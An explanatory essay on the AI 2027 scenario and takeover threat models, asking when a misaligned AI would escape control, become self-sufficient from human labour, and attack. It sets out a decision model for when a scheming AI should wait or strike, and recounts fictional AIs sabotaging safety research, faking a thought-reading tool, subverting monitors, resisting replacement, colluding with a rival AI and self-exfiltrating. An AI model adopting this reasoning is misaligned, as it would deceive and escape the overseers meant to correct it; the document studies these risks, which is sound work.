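# Why misaligned-AI scenarios wait for robots, and what changes if the robots come late

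## The race ending of AI 2027, date by date

In a hypothetical AI takeover, an artificial intelligence gains lasting control over the world, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Researchers who take the possibility seriously sometimes write month-by-month scenarios, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step where the story fails. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI development, published one of the best known, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It has two endings. In the darker one, an AI is out of human control by the end of 2027, but humanity survives until the middle of 2030. In those two and a half years, the AI advises governments, directs factories and builds robots.

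### The scenario and its authors

Five people wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, leads the group. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material as a story. They describe writing the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people.

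The year in the title was the group's mode, the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever human experts can do). Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later, because a forecast of this kind gives a little probability to each of many later years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, and both men have revised them since. A month after publication, Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that the story was "just one particular scenario".

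The intervals between events are guesses too. In the scenario, going from a good AI engineer to an AI that beats everyone at everything takes most of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. From October 2027 onwards in the scenario, they are guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

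### Two terms and a fork

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain trains a series of models, each of which helps build the next.

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. OpenBrain writes the intended goals in a document called the "Spec" and trains its models to follow it. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, so the model ends up with the goals that scored best in training. Agent-3, the model of early 2027, is misaligned but does not plot against the company, while Agent-4, which arrives in September, does. Its goals are to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown, and it gives roughly no weight to human preferences. *AI 2027* compares it to a chief executive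 who complies with regulations only as far as he must.

A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. OpenBrain has one in December 2027, nine months after its first superhuman programmer. The definition covers only thinking, so an AI can meet it without being able to do any physical work. Kokotajlo expects this of the first superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today when it appears inside a company. Physical bottlenecks will then limit the AI, and it will have reason to acquire robots to get past them, whether its aim is to earn money, strengthen one country against another or take over the world.

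The two endings split in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found that Agent-4 does better at some alignment work when they add random noise to the model, as though it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Neither finding proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

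In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down, returns to a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read, and builds from there to a superintelligence that serves the committee. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group wrote this ending second, by looking for the smallest change to the story that would plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome. He described it as humanity getting quite lucky and said it was not a recommendation. Special economic zones full of robot factories also appear in this ending, on much the same schedule, but most people end up rich and idle. The outcome therefore depends as much on the goals of the AI directing the robots as on the robots themselves.

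### From the vote to the killing

In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4's main assignment is to design its successor, and it builds Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November, OpenBrain starts using 400,000 copies of Agent-5 internally. Agent-4 and two obsolete models monitor them.

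By December 2027 members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most of those with access spend hours a day with it. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup by then. Agent-5 judges the attempt too risky, since humans could probably still "pull the plug", and it cares more about reliability than speed. Instead it gives advice, trades favours and perhaps uses a little blackmail when it is sure nobody will find out. Hardly anyone is alarmed, because the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and people enjoy their new apps. The narrator later says this was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

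In 2028 the AI begins to act in the physical world, at first through human workers. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and let an AI plan production. Displaced workers flock to the zones for the very high pay. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions for building factories whose designs are generations ahead of anything they know. The factories produce some consumer goods and weapons, but mostly more manufacturing capacity. By the end of the year the zones are making a million new robots a month. AI 2027 defends this pace by comparing it with American war production in the 1940s.

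The rivalry driving these events is partly a sham. DeepCent's model is misaligned in its own way, and early in 2028 it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself given the chance. The two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 the agreement becomes a public peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The new AI is officially meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs it replaces and has no rival.

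By late 2029 the zones have spread around the world and humans realise that they are obsolete. Leaders and managers keep doing their jobs as a charade, and most other people live on a lavish basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs would overpower them in a fight, but people become more trusting with every week that passes without a betrayal.

By early 2030 the robot economy, meaning the factories, mines and machines that AI and robots run to produce more of the same, has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the areas where people live. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build there too, and for about three months it puts up factories and solar panels around the inhabitants. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. The robots then spread through the solar system.

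### Three dates for one takeover

The final chapter is headed "2030: Takeover", so "takeover" there refers to the killing. Kokotajlo had earlier argued for a different usage. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* proposes that the date to care about is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day can come years before any AI gives orders to anyone. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors are about to build their own. The point of no return has already passed, though conquest might take years more.

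By the essay's usage, the takeover in *AI 2027* happens in 2027. By the chapter heading, it happens in 2030. Nearly all the robots arrive in between, so a question such as "does takeover have to wait for robots?" has no answer until one says which event is meant. Three events need separate names:

- *Loss of control* is the point after which humans can no longer realistically correct or shut down the AI, whether or not they know it.
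- *Self-sufficiency* is the state in which AIs and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died.
- The *open move* is the moment the AI stops pretending to cooperate and acts against humans.

In AI 2027, humans lose control around the end of 2027. December 2027 is the last month in which they have a plausible chance of keeping it. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. To get this far it needs only the trust of a few hundred powerful people and free use of OpenBrain's computers, not a robot army. Kokotajlo's point of no return could come slightly earlier, in October, when the vote goes against the worried researchers at OpenBrain and they can only hope they were wrong. However, the government could probably still switch Agent-5 off during the next two months if it changed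 its mind.

AI 2027 gives no date for when the robot economy becomes self-sufficient, so we can only estimate a range. The end of 2028 looks too early, because the zones are not yet autonomous. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' doubling time would be about a year if they were, and that it is shorter in practice because the zones can trade with the human economy. The young robot economy depends on shipments from the human one, according to a footnote, and at first on human mines, according to an appendix. They expect this dependence to end when the robot economy has grown about as large as the human economy, because its needs then exceed anything humans could supply. By late 2029 a few niche industries still trade with it, such as people collecting old equipment to sell as scrap.

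That puts self-sufficiency somewhere in 2029, so the robot build-up, the period between superintelligence and self-sufficiency, lasts one to two years. This inference could be wrong, because people whose work adds almost nothing to output are obsolete in an economist's sense, but a machine economy could still rely on a handful of them for some small, essential task. The scenario mentions no such task.

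The open move is the easiest of the three events to place. It comes in mid-2030, at the same time as the killing, since Consensus-1 shows no hostility before then. In other stories the two could happen separately, because an AI could seize power openly and leave people alive. The open move comes about two and a half years after loss of control and six to eighteen months after self-sufficiency.

### What sets off the open move

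There are two accounts of what triggers the AI's attack. In a short summary on the scenario's website, the AI releases its weapon once enough robots exist, and industrialisation then continues without people. Kokotajlo told Douthat nearly the same thing, that the AIs wait until they have "enough hard power that they don't have to pretend anymore".

In the full text, the robots are in place long before anyone dies. People know by late 2029 that they would lose to Consensus-1, but it still waits because further consolidation improves its chance of success. It acts only after it has run out of unoccupied space, spent three months building around the inhabitants, and found them "too much of an impediment". This version also appears in the interview, a few lines after the other, when Douthat compares the killing to exterminating a colony of bunnies that makes it a little harder to grow carrots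 in the back garden, and Kokotajlo says yes.

The versions are compatible. In the scenario, the AI needs robots before it can move openly against humans, because killing everyone in early 2028 would have killed the workers who supplied its factories and kept its power on. Competition for land gives an AI that can already do without humans a reason to get rid of them at a particular time. That reason could arise months or years after the AI stops needing them.

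In the full text of AI 2027, the date of the killing depends on the robot production schedule, how fast the robot economy grows once it is self-sufficient, and how much room it has before it crowds people. Someone who has read only the summary could miss the last two and conclude that robots five years late would mean a killing five years late. The faster the economy grows, the less extra room delays the crowding. If the robot economy and its need for land both double every year, giving it twice as much land postpones the crowding by a single year.

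In AI 2027, people approve every expansion that Consensus-1 asks for. They still obstruct the AI because they occupy the land, so giving way does not remove the conflict.

The occasion for an attack is also less certain to arise than self-sufficiency. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that Agent-4 could preserve the Earth if it regarded the planet as special, and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. An AI with even a slight preference for leaving people alone might therefore become self-sufficient and never attack, in which case humanity would permanently lose control but survive. Agent-4 has no such preference, and in December 2027 the risk is its only reason not to attack. By 2030, Consensus-1, which carries Agent-4's goals forward, can attack at almost no risk, so a modest gain in land is reason enough.

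## Why a misaligned AI would wait before moving openly

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027 but prefers reliability to speed. A footnote explains that the AI would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe it could ever reach if it started colonising space a few years later, but could lose everything if it acted too soon. Humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so they might stop the AI for good or set it back a long way.

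### What a few years' delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied the same reasoning to humanity. He argued that a small change in the chance of ever settling space matters far more than when settlement starts, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might move the start by years or decades. This holds even though delay loses a vast number of potential lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about ten trillion stars, and on his most conservative estimate, each second's delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still calculated that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

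The calculation gives the same result for Agent-5. If it wants resources that will last a billion years, waiting two and a half years loses it about one part in 400 million of their value, so waiting is worthwhile if it improves the AI's chance of success by more than that. Such an AI has reason to hurry only if something might go wrong in the meantime.

Bostrom later described how an AI that reasons like this would behave, a pattern he called the *treacherous turn*, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (the passage is also available as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). The AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, researchers test a promising AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it behaves well. They let it out because people have concluded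 from years of experience with driverless cars and military drones that smarter machines are safer, and because past predictions of disaster have always been wrong.

Much the same happens in AI 2027, where by mid-2028 people mock the AI safety community for predicting disasters that haven't happened. An AI that shares human goals and a misaligned AI that is waiting would both behave well during this period, so people learn little from each further year of good behaviour about which one they have.

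### Winning the fight and surviving it

The footnote about Agent-5 mentions only the danger that humans would win. Winning too early would also be a problem for the AI, because in early 2028 it still depends on human workers for power and spare parts.

A misaligned AI that moves openly could lose, or it could win and then lack the workers to run the infrastructure it depends on. Better weapons and more influence over governments make it more likely to win, but they do not keep a power plant running. Robots can help with both problems. An AI that left people alive and at work would still have to win, but it could put off replacing them.

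An AI that means to kill everyone succeeds only if it also survives afterwards. Suppose it has a 75% chance of defeating humanity and, if it does, an 80% chance that its machines can keep going without humans. Its chance of success is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. An AI can act now and succeed with probability p0, or wait T years and then succeed with probability p1. While it waits it runs a yearly risk h, the *hazard of waiting*: the chance that humans expose or replace it, or that a rival overtakes it, before it acts. If any of these happens, it gets nothing. Waiting is the better choice if

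p1 × (1 − h)^T > p0.

For example, an AI might have a 0.6 chance of succeeding if it acts now (p0) and a 0.99 chance if it gets through a two-year wait (p1). With a hazard of 10% a year, it has a 0.81 chance of getting through both years and a 0.80 chance of succeeding overall, so it should wait. With a hazard of 30% a year, its overall chance if it waits falls to 0.49, so it should act now. The two options are equally good at a hazard of about 22% a year.

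The break-even hazard depends heavily on how good the AI's chances already are:

| Chance of success now | Chance after two years | Yearly hazard above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 45% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 22% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 2% |

A weak AI will tolerate a lot of risk while it waits because it has little to lose. As it gets stronger, smaller risks are enough to make it act. Once its chance of success reaches 99%, more waiting can add at most one percentage point, so even a risk of 1% a year is enough. Consensus-1's long wait in 2029 makes sense only if the risk it faces while waiting has fallen almost to zero.

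An AI whose chances never improve has no reason to wait and then attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, worked out this case by assuming that an attack always succeeds. The AI in his model receives a reward r at every time step, and each step's reward counts only γ times as much as the one before. As long as it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p at each step. An attack subtracts C from its reward once and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. Cooperating for ever is then worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and attacking at once is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

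With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and an attack is worth 99r − C. The AI should attack at once unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward by doing so. If the loss is larger, it should never attack, since neither the loss nor the danger changes with time. The more Saklakov's AI cares about the future, the more it gains by attacking immediately. Caring about the future leads Agent-5 to wait instead, because it expects its chances to improve.

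Saklakov also found no stable peace when both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, since the humans then have reason to shut it down first. A hidden AI avoids this by keeping its incentives secret, so it can lose its reason to wait as soon as someone discovers it.

### What could go wrong while it waits

The hazard can be high even if no single danger looks serious. If an AI faces a 10% yearly risk of replacement, an 8% risk of exposure and a 6% risk that a rival overtakes it, its chance of avoiding all three for a year is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94, or about 0.78, which makes the hazard about 22%.

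*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that ordinary development could endanger a waiting AI's plans, because further training may change its goals. Its developers might not care, or even notice, if one strange goal replaced another, but the AI would lose whatever it was waiting for. Kokotajlo similarly told Douthat that the AIs play along because developers would otherwise retrain them, which would stop them from achieving what they want.

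An AI that understands how its developers train it might be able to protect its goals by steering its training. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and the post's author doubts that it is easy. If an AI becomes able to attempt a takeover before it learns to do this, it may have to attack unprepared or risk losing its goals.

The company could also drop the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, for example because a competitor releases a better one or the chief executive is sacked. The author suggests estimating a yearly "death rate" for AI projects and guesses that it is lower than the risk from training. But an AI can do less about such events than about training, so even one that has learned to protect its goals might not be able to wait for the last few percentage points in its chance of success.

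Replacement threatens a misaligned AI only if its successor will have different goals. In the passage on the treacherous turn, Bostrom described an AI that does not mind termination because it expects its developers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose so that the engineers think they have learned something and trust the next system more. "Survival" in the model therefore has to mean the survival of the AI's goals, in this system or a later one.

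### AIs that expect replacement

Most AIs should expect their developers to replace them within a year or two. In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, examined what a misaligned AI would do about this. It considers AIs that conspire against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its fictional example is CoCo-Q, a model that has automated software engineering by March 2028. CoCo-Q wants power and finds several security holes in its data centre, but none gives it a good enough chance of winning to justify the risk of getting caught. So it does its job, quietly sabotages safety research and never attempts a takeover. In December its company deploys CoCo-R, which can do all AI research by itself, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

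Under the simple model, if CoCo-Q is sure to lose its place to an AI with other goals, waiting is worth nothing, and it should act even with a 1% chance of success. That is wrong because the model allows only two choices, and CoCo-Q can also try to influence what comes after it, for instance by leaving the company easier for a later AI to subvert. This helps CoCo-Q only if the later AI shares its goals or rewards it for the help. But two misaligned AIs may well want different things, and CoCo-Q cannot negotiate with a successor that does not exist yet. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but CoCo-Q's developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and CoCo-Q would have to do better than they did, in secret and with less feedback.

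Since these options are poor, Redwood Research suggests that humans make a better offer. A company could promise money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests if the AI reveals its misalignment and stops its sabotage. An AI that accepted would reveal itself early, without attacking anyone. It would have to believe that humans will pay, so a follow-up, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, favours deals that the parties can complete and check soon.

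Some experimental evidence suggests that the threat of replacement can set off hostile behaviour in much weaker systems. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models had access to a fictional company's emails. In some versions, a model could learn from them that the company planned to replace it with an AI that had different goals. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts, the tests showed that models could act against the company's interests and human safety when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The researchers had built the situation to create that conflict, so the tests do not show how often this would happen in normal use. None of these models had a realistic chance of taking over the world, either. But an AI may react to the threat of replacement without comparing its chances now with its chances in two years.

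Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can automate all of AI research, because it then has more power and less supervision. Agent-4 has reached this point.

### How AI 2027 removes each danger

Agent-4's wait comes closest to ending when it is exposed and the committee votes on whether to keep using it. Waiting is still the right choice. If Agent-4 has an even chance of surviving the vote and is nearly certain to win later, waiting gives it about a 50% chance of success. It would be very unlikely to do as well by fighting humanity in October 2027.

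In the race ending, the AI's risk of exposure shrinks quickly after the vote. Agent-4 was already holding back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Agent-5 designs much of its own monitoring system. It also supplies a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test but always reports that Agent-5 means no harm.

Agent-4 avoids being replaced by a successor it doesn't want by underperforming on research that would produce one, and then building Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Redwood Research's doubts about CoCo-Q apply here too, because OpenBrain failed to give Agent-4 the intended goals, and Agent-4 could fail with Agent-5 in the same way. *AI 2027* argues that Agent-4 has a better chance because it has far more labour to put into the problem, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers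 and many weaker AIs.

Agent-5 removes the remaining danger, DeepCent's AI, by striking a bargain with it. The two AIs can trust each other because they design Consensus-1 together and install it gradually on both sides' computers. If one side hides some old machines, Consensus-1 will find them, because it will by then be running that side's infrastructure. The bargain works only if the two AIs can give Consensus-1 exactly the goals they agreed on.

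The scenario therefore removes two of the three dangers by assuming that AIs are better than humans at controlling their successors. If they aren't, Agent-4 cannot count on Agent-5, and neither superintelligence can count on the treaty. Both would then have more reason to act early.

The dangers are harder to avoid in another AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). OpenBrain starts 2027 with two American competitors only a month behind. Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain will quite likely discover its misalignment, so it prepares to escape. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with the Chinese AI. In late October a competitor's model helps test Agent-4, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. On 5 November it releases itself to the public and offers its help to the leaders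 of several dozen countries.

Agent-4 has openly defied the American government, though it still tells foreign leaders that it wants to help humanity. It cannot take over soon, and it is considering both conquest and a deal with humans. The threat of shutdown has made it act about two and a half years before Consensus-1 does in AI 2027, but it starts by finding hosts and allies. An early open move could look like this, and humans would have some time to respond.

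### Is the AI patient, united and willing to gamble?

An AI that fit Bostrom's term "wise singleton" would be well suited to this kind of waiting. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of his chapters, describes a wise singleton as patient, aware of the risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and without opponents. Real AIs could fall short of this in several ways.

An AI may value later success less than earlier success, and this discounting has the same effect as an additional hazard. With p0 = 0.6, p1 = 0.99 and a two-year wait, an AI that discounts success by 10% for each year of delay will tolerate a hazard of only about 13%. If it discounts by 25% a year, it should act at once even if waiting is safe.

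Bostrom's argument about space colonisation still holds if future benefits are discounted somewhat, but he noted that it changes for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. They would want faster progress, because the people they care about might die before the benefits arrive. An AI that cared mainly about its own continued operation would have a similar reason to hurry, because it could be out of service long before a successor won. AI 2027 avoids this problem by assuming that individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down but the collective wants to survive. Nobody knows whether training would produce that combination.

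The collective also has to keep its members acting together. Suppose that each of Agent-5's 400,000 copies has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing something rash enough to expose the rest. If the copies behave independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one will do so within a year. This probably overstates the risk, because copies of the same model will tend to make the same choices, but it is hard for copies to stay coordinated when they cannot communicate. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off Agent-4's shared memory and questions isolated copies about their research. Their lies contradict one another, which exposes Agent-4. Redwood Research also considers AIs that lack a single set of goals, with one personality that schemes and another that only tries to get a high score on its current task.

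The simple model also assumes that the AI is indifferent to risk, so that a 60% chance of everything is as good as a guaranteed 60%. Some AIs might prefer a smaller, safer gain. If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its share of the world's resources, it would value a guaranteed thousandth about three times as much as a 1% chance of everything. This is why Redwood Research thinks some early schemers would accept modest offers.

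An AI might still prefer safety after it becomes strong. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argued that even small downsides can outweigh what an AI gains from a violent takeover. As the AI grows more powerful, it can take over more easily, but it might also get more of what it wants by compromise. Such an AI might wait and never attack. Agent-5 is the opposite case because its goals always leave it wanting more.

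Finally, an AI could misjudge its chances. If its chance of success is 0.6 but it believes the chance is 0.9, a hazard of 5% is enough to make it attack. Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how likely such mistakes are. One expected some AIs to strike too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational. The first replied that a system could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals, since training might never have tested that skill. If AIs do vary this way, the first to move openly will probably be unusually impatient or overconfident. Its attempt would be more likely to fail, and people would then be looking for any misaligned AI still in hiding.

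## What it means for AI to manage without human labour

An AI that means to kill everyone has to be able to run without people afterwards. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what that would take. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted a milestone less open to dispute than "artificial general intelligence". Her milestone is a self-sufficient population of AIs, meaning one that, together with its chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

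To survive without human labour, AIs must repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on, and to grow they must also add to it. They could grow at first by making their own code more efficient, which would let them run more copies on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the AIs would need new mines, chip factories and power plants. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and protect their equipment from geomagnetic storms.

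An AI could be clever enough to do all this and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose people still build and maintain the power plants because nobody has given AIs the robots to do it. If everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build robots fast enough to save the grid, although Cotra allows that they might find another solution. The December 2027 superintelligence in *AI 2027* is in this position.

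Cotra thinks it is an advantage that her definition depends on deployment as well as capability. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as AIs can handle it, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Her definition makes clear that someone who expects a much longer delay really disagrees with her about the future.

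Cotra ties self-sufficiency to extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would be "taking themselves down with us". She ties it less closely to takeover in general, because she finds it plausible that AIs could control the world while people still did key physical jobs.

### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The *AI production stack* is everything needed to make and run AI: mines, chip factories, power plants and data centres, and the machines and workers that keep them going. It starts with very pure quartz from specialised mines. Miners drill and blast the rock, drive the loaders and repair the crushers. Without them the mine would stop at once, but AIs already running could continue for years, since only new chips need new quartz. The same is true of most of the metals in chips, cables and motors.

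Wafer makers then grow large silicon crystals, slice them and polish the slices. Technicians service the furnaces, and a power cut can ruin a growing crystal. In the chip factory, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafers.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how much of this work still needs people. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects that most routine tasks in chip factories are already automated. People are still there because machines sometimes break, and the night shift needs someone who knows how to fix them. If those people disappeared, a factory might run for a while on its stocks of gases and chemicals, but small faults would spoil more and more wafers, and one stopped machine could hold up the rest.

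Data centres need builders and then technicians, and both are scarce. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported a shortage of skilled construction workers. Hale (2026), in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, reported that half of the technician jobs at American data centres stay open for over a month. Technicians replace failed servers and maintain the cooling and backup power. Chips can keep running for some time without a technician, but they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops.

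The power supply would probably fail first. People bring fuel to the power plants, watch the control rooms and repair the lines, and without them much of the grid could lose power within days. Backup generators would then run until their fuel ran out. The stack would fail in roughly the reverse of the order in which it produces a working AI, so the lack of new quartz would matter last.

The forecast in *America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030* (Burleigh, 2026) shows that the stack still runs on human labour and needs more of it as it expands. It is weaker evidence of how many people the stack could not do without, because many of the new jobs come from growth, and AIs that only had to survive could stop building for a few years.

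### How long the equipment would last

Many individual machines would outlast the grid. A solar panel can work for about thirty years, and a chip may last for decades if something keeps it cool and free of dust. AIs with their own panels and batteries might therefore get through the first weeks after the grid fails.

Some people in online debates about AI risk imagine an extreme case, in which a single human-level AI runs on one chip and one solar panel and controls two robots. The robots repair each other and scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and every chip they find runs another copy of the AI. In time the copies rebuild an industry, which could be much simpler than today's because manufacturers have designed their supply chains to minimise cost rather than complexity. For example, chipmakers can draw circuits with a beam of electrons, using machines far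 easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines. This method is too slow for the human economy, but AIs with plenty of time could build millions of the machines.

Whether these scavengers count as self-sufficient depends on whether they could start making chips before the old ones wore out. Suppose 5% of the remaining chips fail each year. Half would be left after about 13 years and a fifth after 30, so a small, patient population would have decades to start production. But the story assumes that one chip can run a human-level AI. If a single copy needed thousands of chips in one building, the AIs would have to keep the power and cooling going there from the first day.

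Robots are likely to wear out much sooner than human bodies, which can work for decades and heal when cut. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. A more basic problem is that most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work, as Epoch AI notes in *How fast could robot production scale up*.

A robot that breaks every week is a commercial failure, but AIs with no human workers to fall back on might put up with it, provided that each repair takes less robot labour than the robot supplies between breakdowns. Suppose a robot works for seven days before it breaks, and repairing it takes two days of robot labour, including making the parts. Then 29% of all robot labour goes on repairs, which leaves plenty for mines and power plants. If a repair takes eight days of labour, the robots can't keep themselves going.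 Building more of them beforehand doesn't help for long, because each one adds its own repairs.

Robots don't have to match the human body, though. Lee thinks that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after existing machines were fitted with bigger knobs.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

An industry can come to need people less and less over many years. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marked three thresholds along the way:

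- At *adequacy*, machines can produce something by themselves. Removing the humans would still be a catastrophe for output, but output would not fall to zero.
- At *parity*, losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans.
- At *supremacy*, removing the humans would raise output.

Cotra thinks no major sector has ever reached adequacy. If people couldn't do any farm work, tractors and harvesters would stand still and output would fall by 100%. She guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines instead. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. In chess, by contrast, computers have reached supremacy. A human paired with one can avoid weakening its play only by agreeing to every move.

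Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) uses a slightly different test, under which AI reaches parity in a field when firing all the humans would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. When the paper applies this test to AI production, it allows the AIs a short time to repurpose robots and factories. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency is stricter because the AIs have to keep their power on from the moment people die.

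Cotra treats the whole production stack as one sector. Adequacy in that sector is close to self-sufficiency, but self-sufficiency also requires the AIs to produce more equipment than wears out. Suppose that, with human help, the stack adds new equipment worth 40% of its existing stock each year, while 10% of the stock wears out. If the humans vanish, the stack will shrink unless it keeps at least a quarter of its former output. A stack that kept 5% would be adequate, but it would shrink unless the AIs found improvements in time.

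Even parity might not be enough for AI to manage without human labour. If losing the humans would cut output by 80% and losing the AIs would cut it by 90%, the stack has passed parity, but without people it would keep only a fifth of its output, which in this example is too little.

In the same post, Cotra guessed that AI research was very close to adequacy, that parity could follow a couple of years later and that supremacy might take another year. After that, she expects progress in AI production to depend mainly on deploying AIs widely enough and building enough robots and other machinery for them to operate. Redwood Research reports her median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production.

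In *AI 2027*, the world of late 2029 is close to supremacy. It falls just short if the people who still collect scrap for the robot economy add anything, because removing them would then slightly reduce output. By the spring of 2030, the inhabitants occupy land that Consensus-1 would otherwise build on. Removing them would now raise output, so the world has passed the last threshold.

A patient AI has little reason to wait for supremacy, because even a century of very low output would hardly matter to it. It should worry about whether the stack would recover at all, which suggests waiting for adequacy, plus some margin for wear and mistakes.

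It is hard to tell how large a margin the AI needs. Cotra argues that nobody will easily notice when AIs become adequate at research, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. She expects self-sufficiency to be similarly unclear for a period, when robots do most of the work but people still do odd jobs throughout the stack and may or may not be easy to replace. An AI could run one factory without staff as an experiment, but testing the entire stack would mean sending everyone home, including workers at the suppliers' own suppliers. An AI that can't run this test has a reason to keep waiting even after it could probably survive without people.

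### How many people the AIs still need

Cotra's other measure is the number of people the AIs need. In the debate with Lee, she asked how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions. She would like somebody to make a detailed count of the people, machines and power plants that support a population of millions of AIs, and then track how the number of people falls.

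She thinks the risk of takeover depends a great deal on whether AI would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number falls to the thousands or hundreds, it becomes a different kind of risk, because a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough. She also asks how skilled they would have to be, since a thousand people who can follow instructions through an earpiece are much easier to find than a thousand experienced chip engineers.

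The number of people needed to keep AIs running depends on how many AIs there are and how long they must last. Keeping one data centre on for a month takes far fewer people than replacing its chips for fifty years. A fall in the number of people needed is therefore informative only if the number of AIs and the period stay the same.

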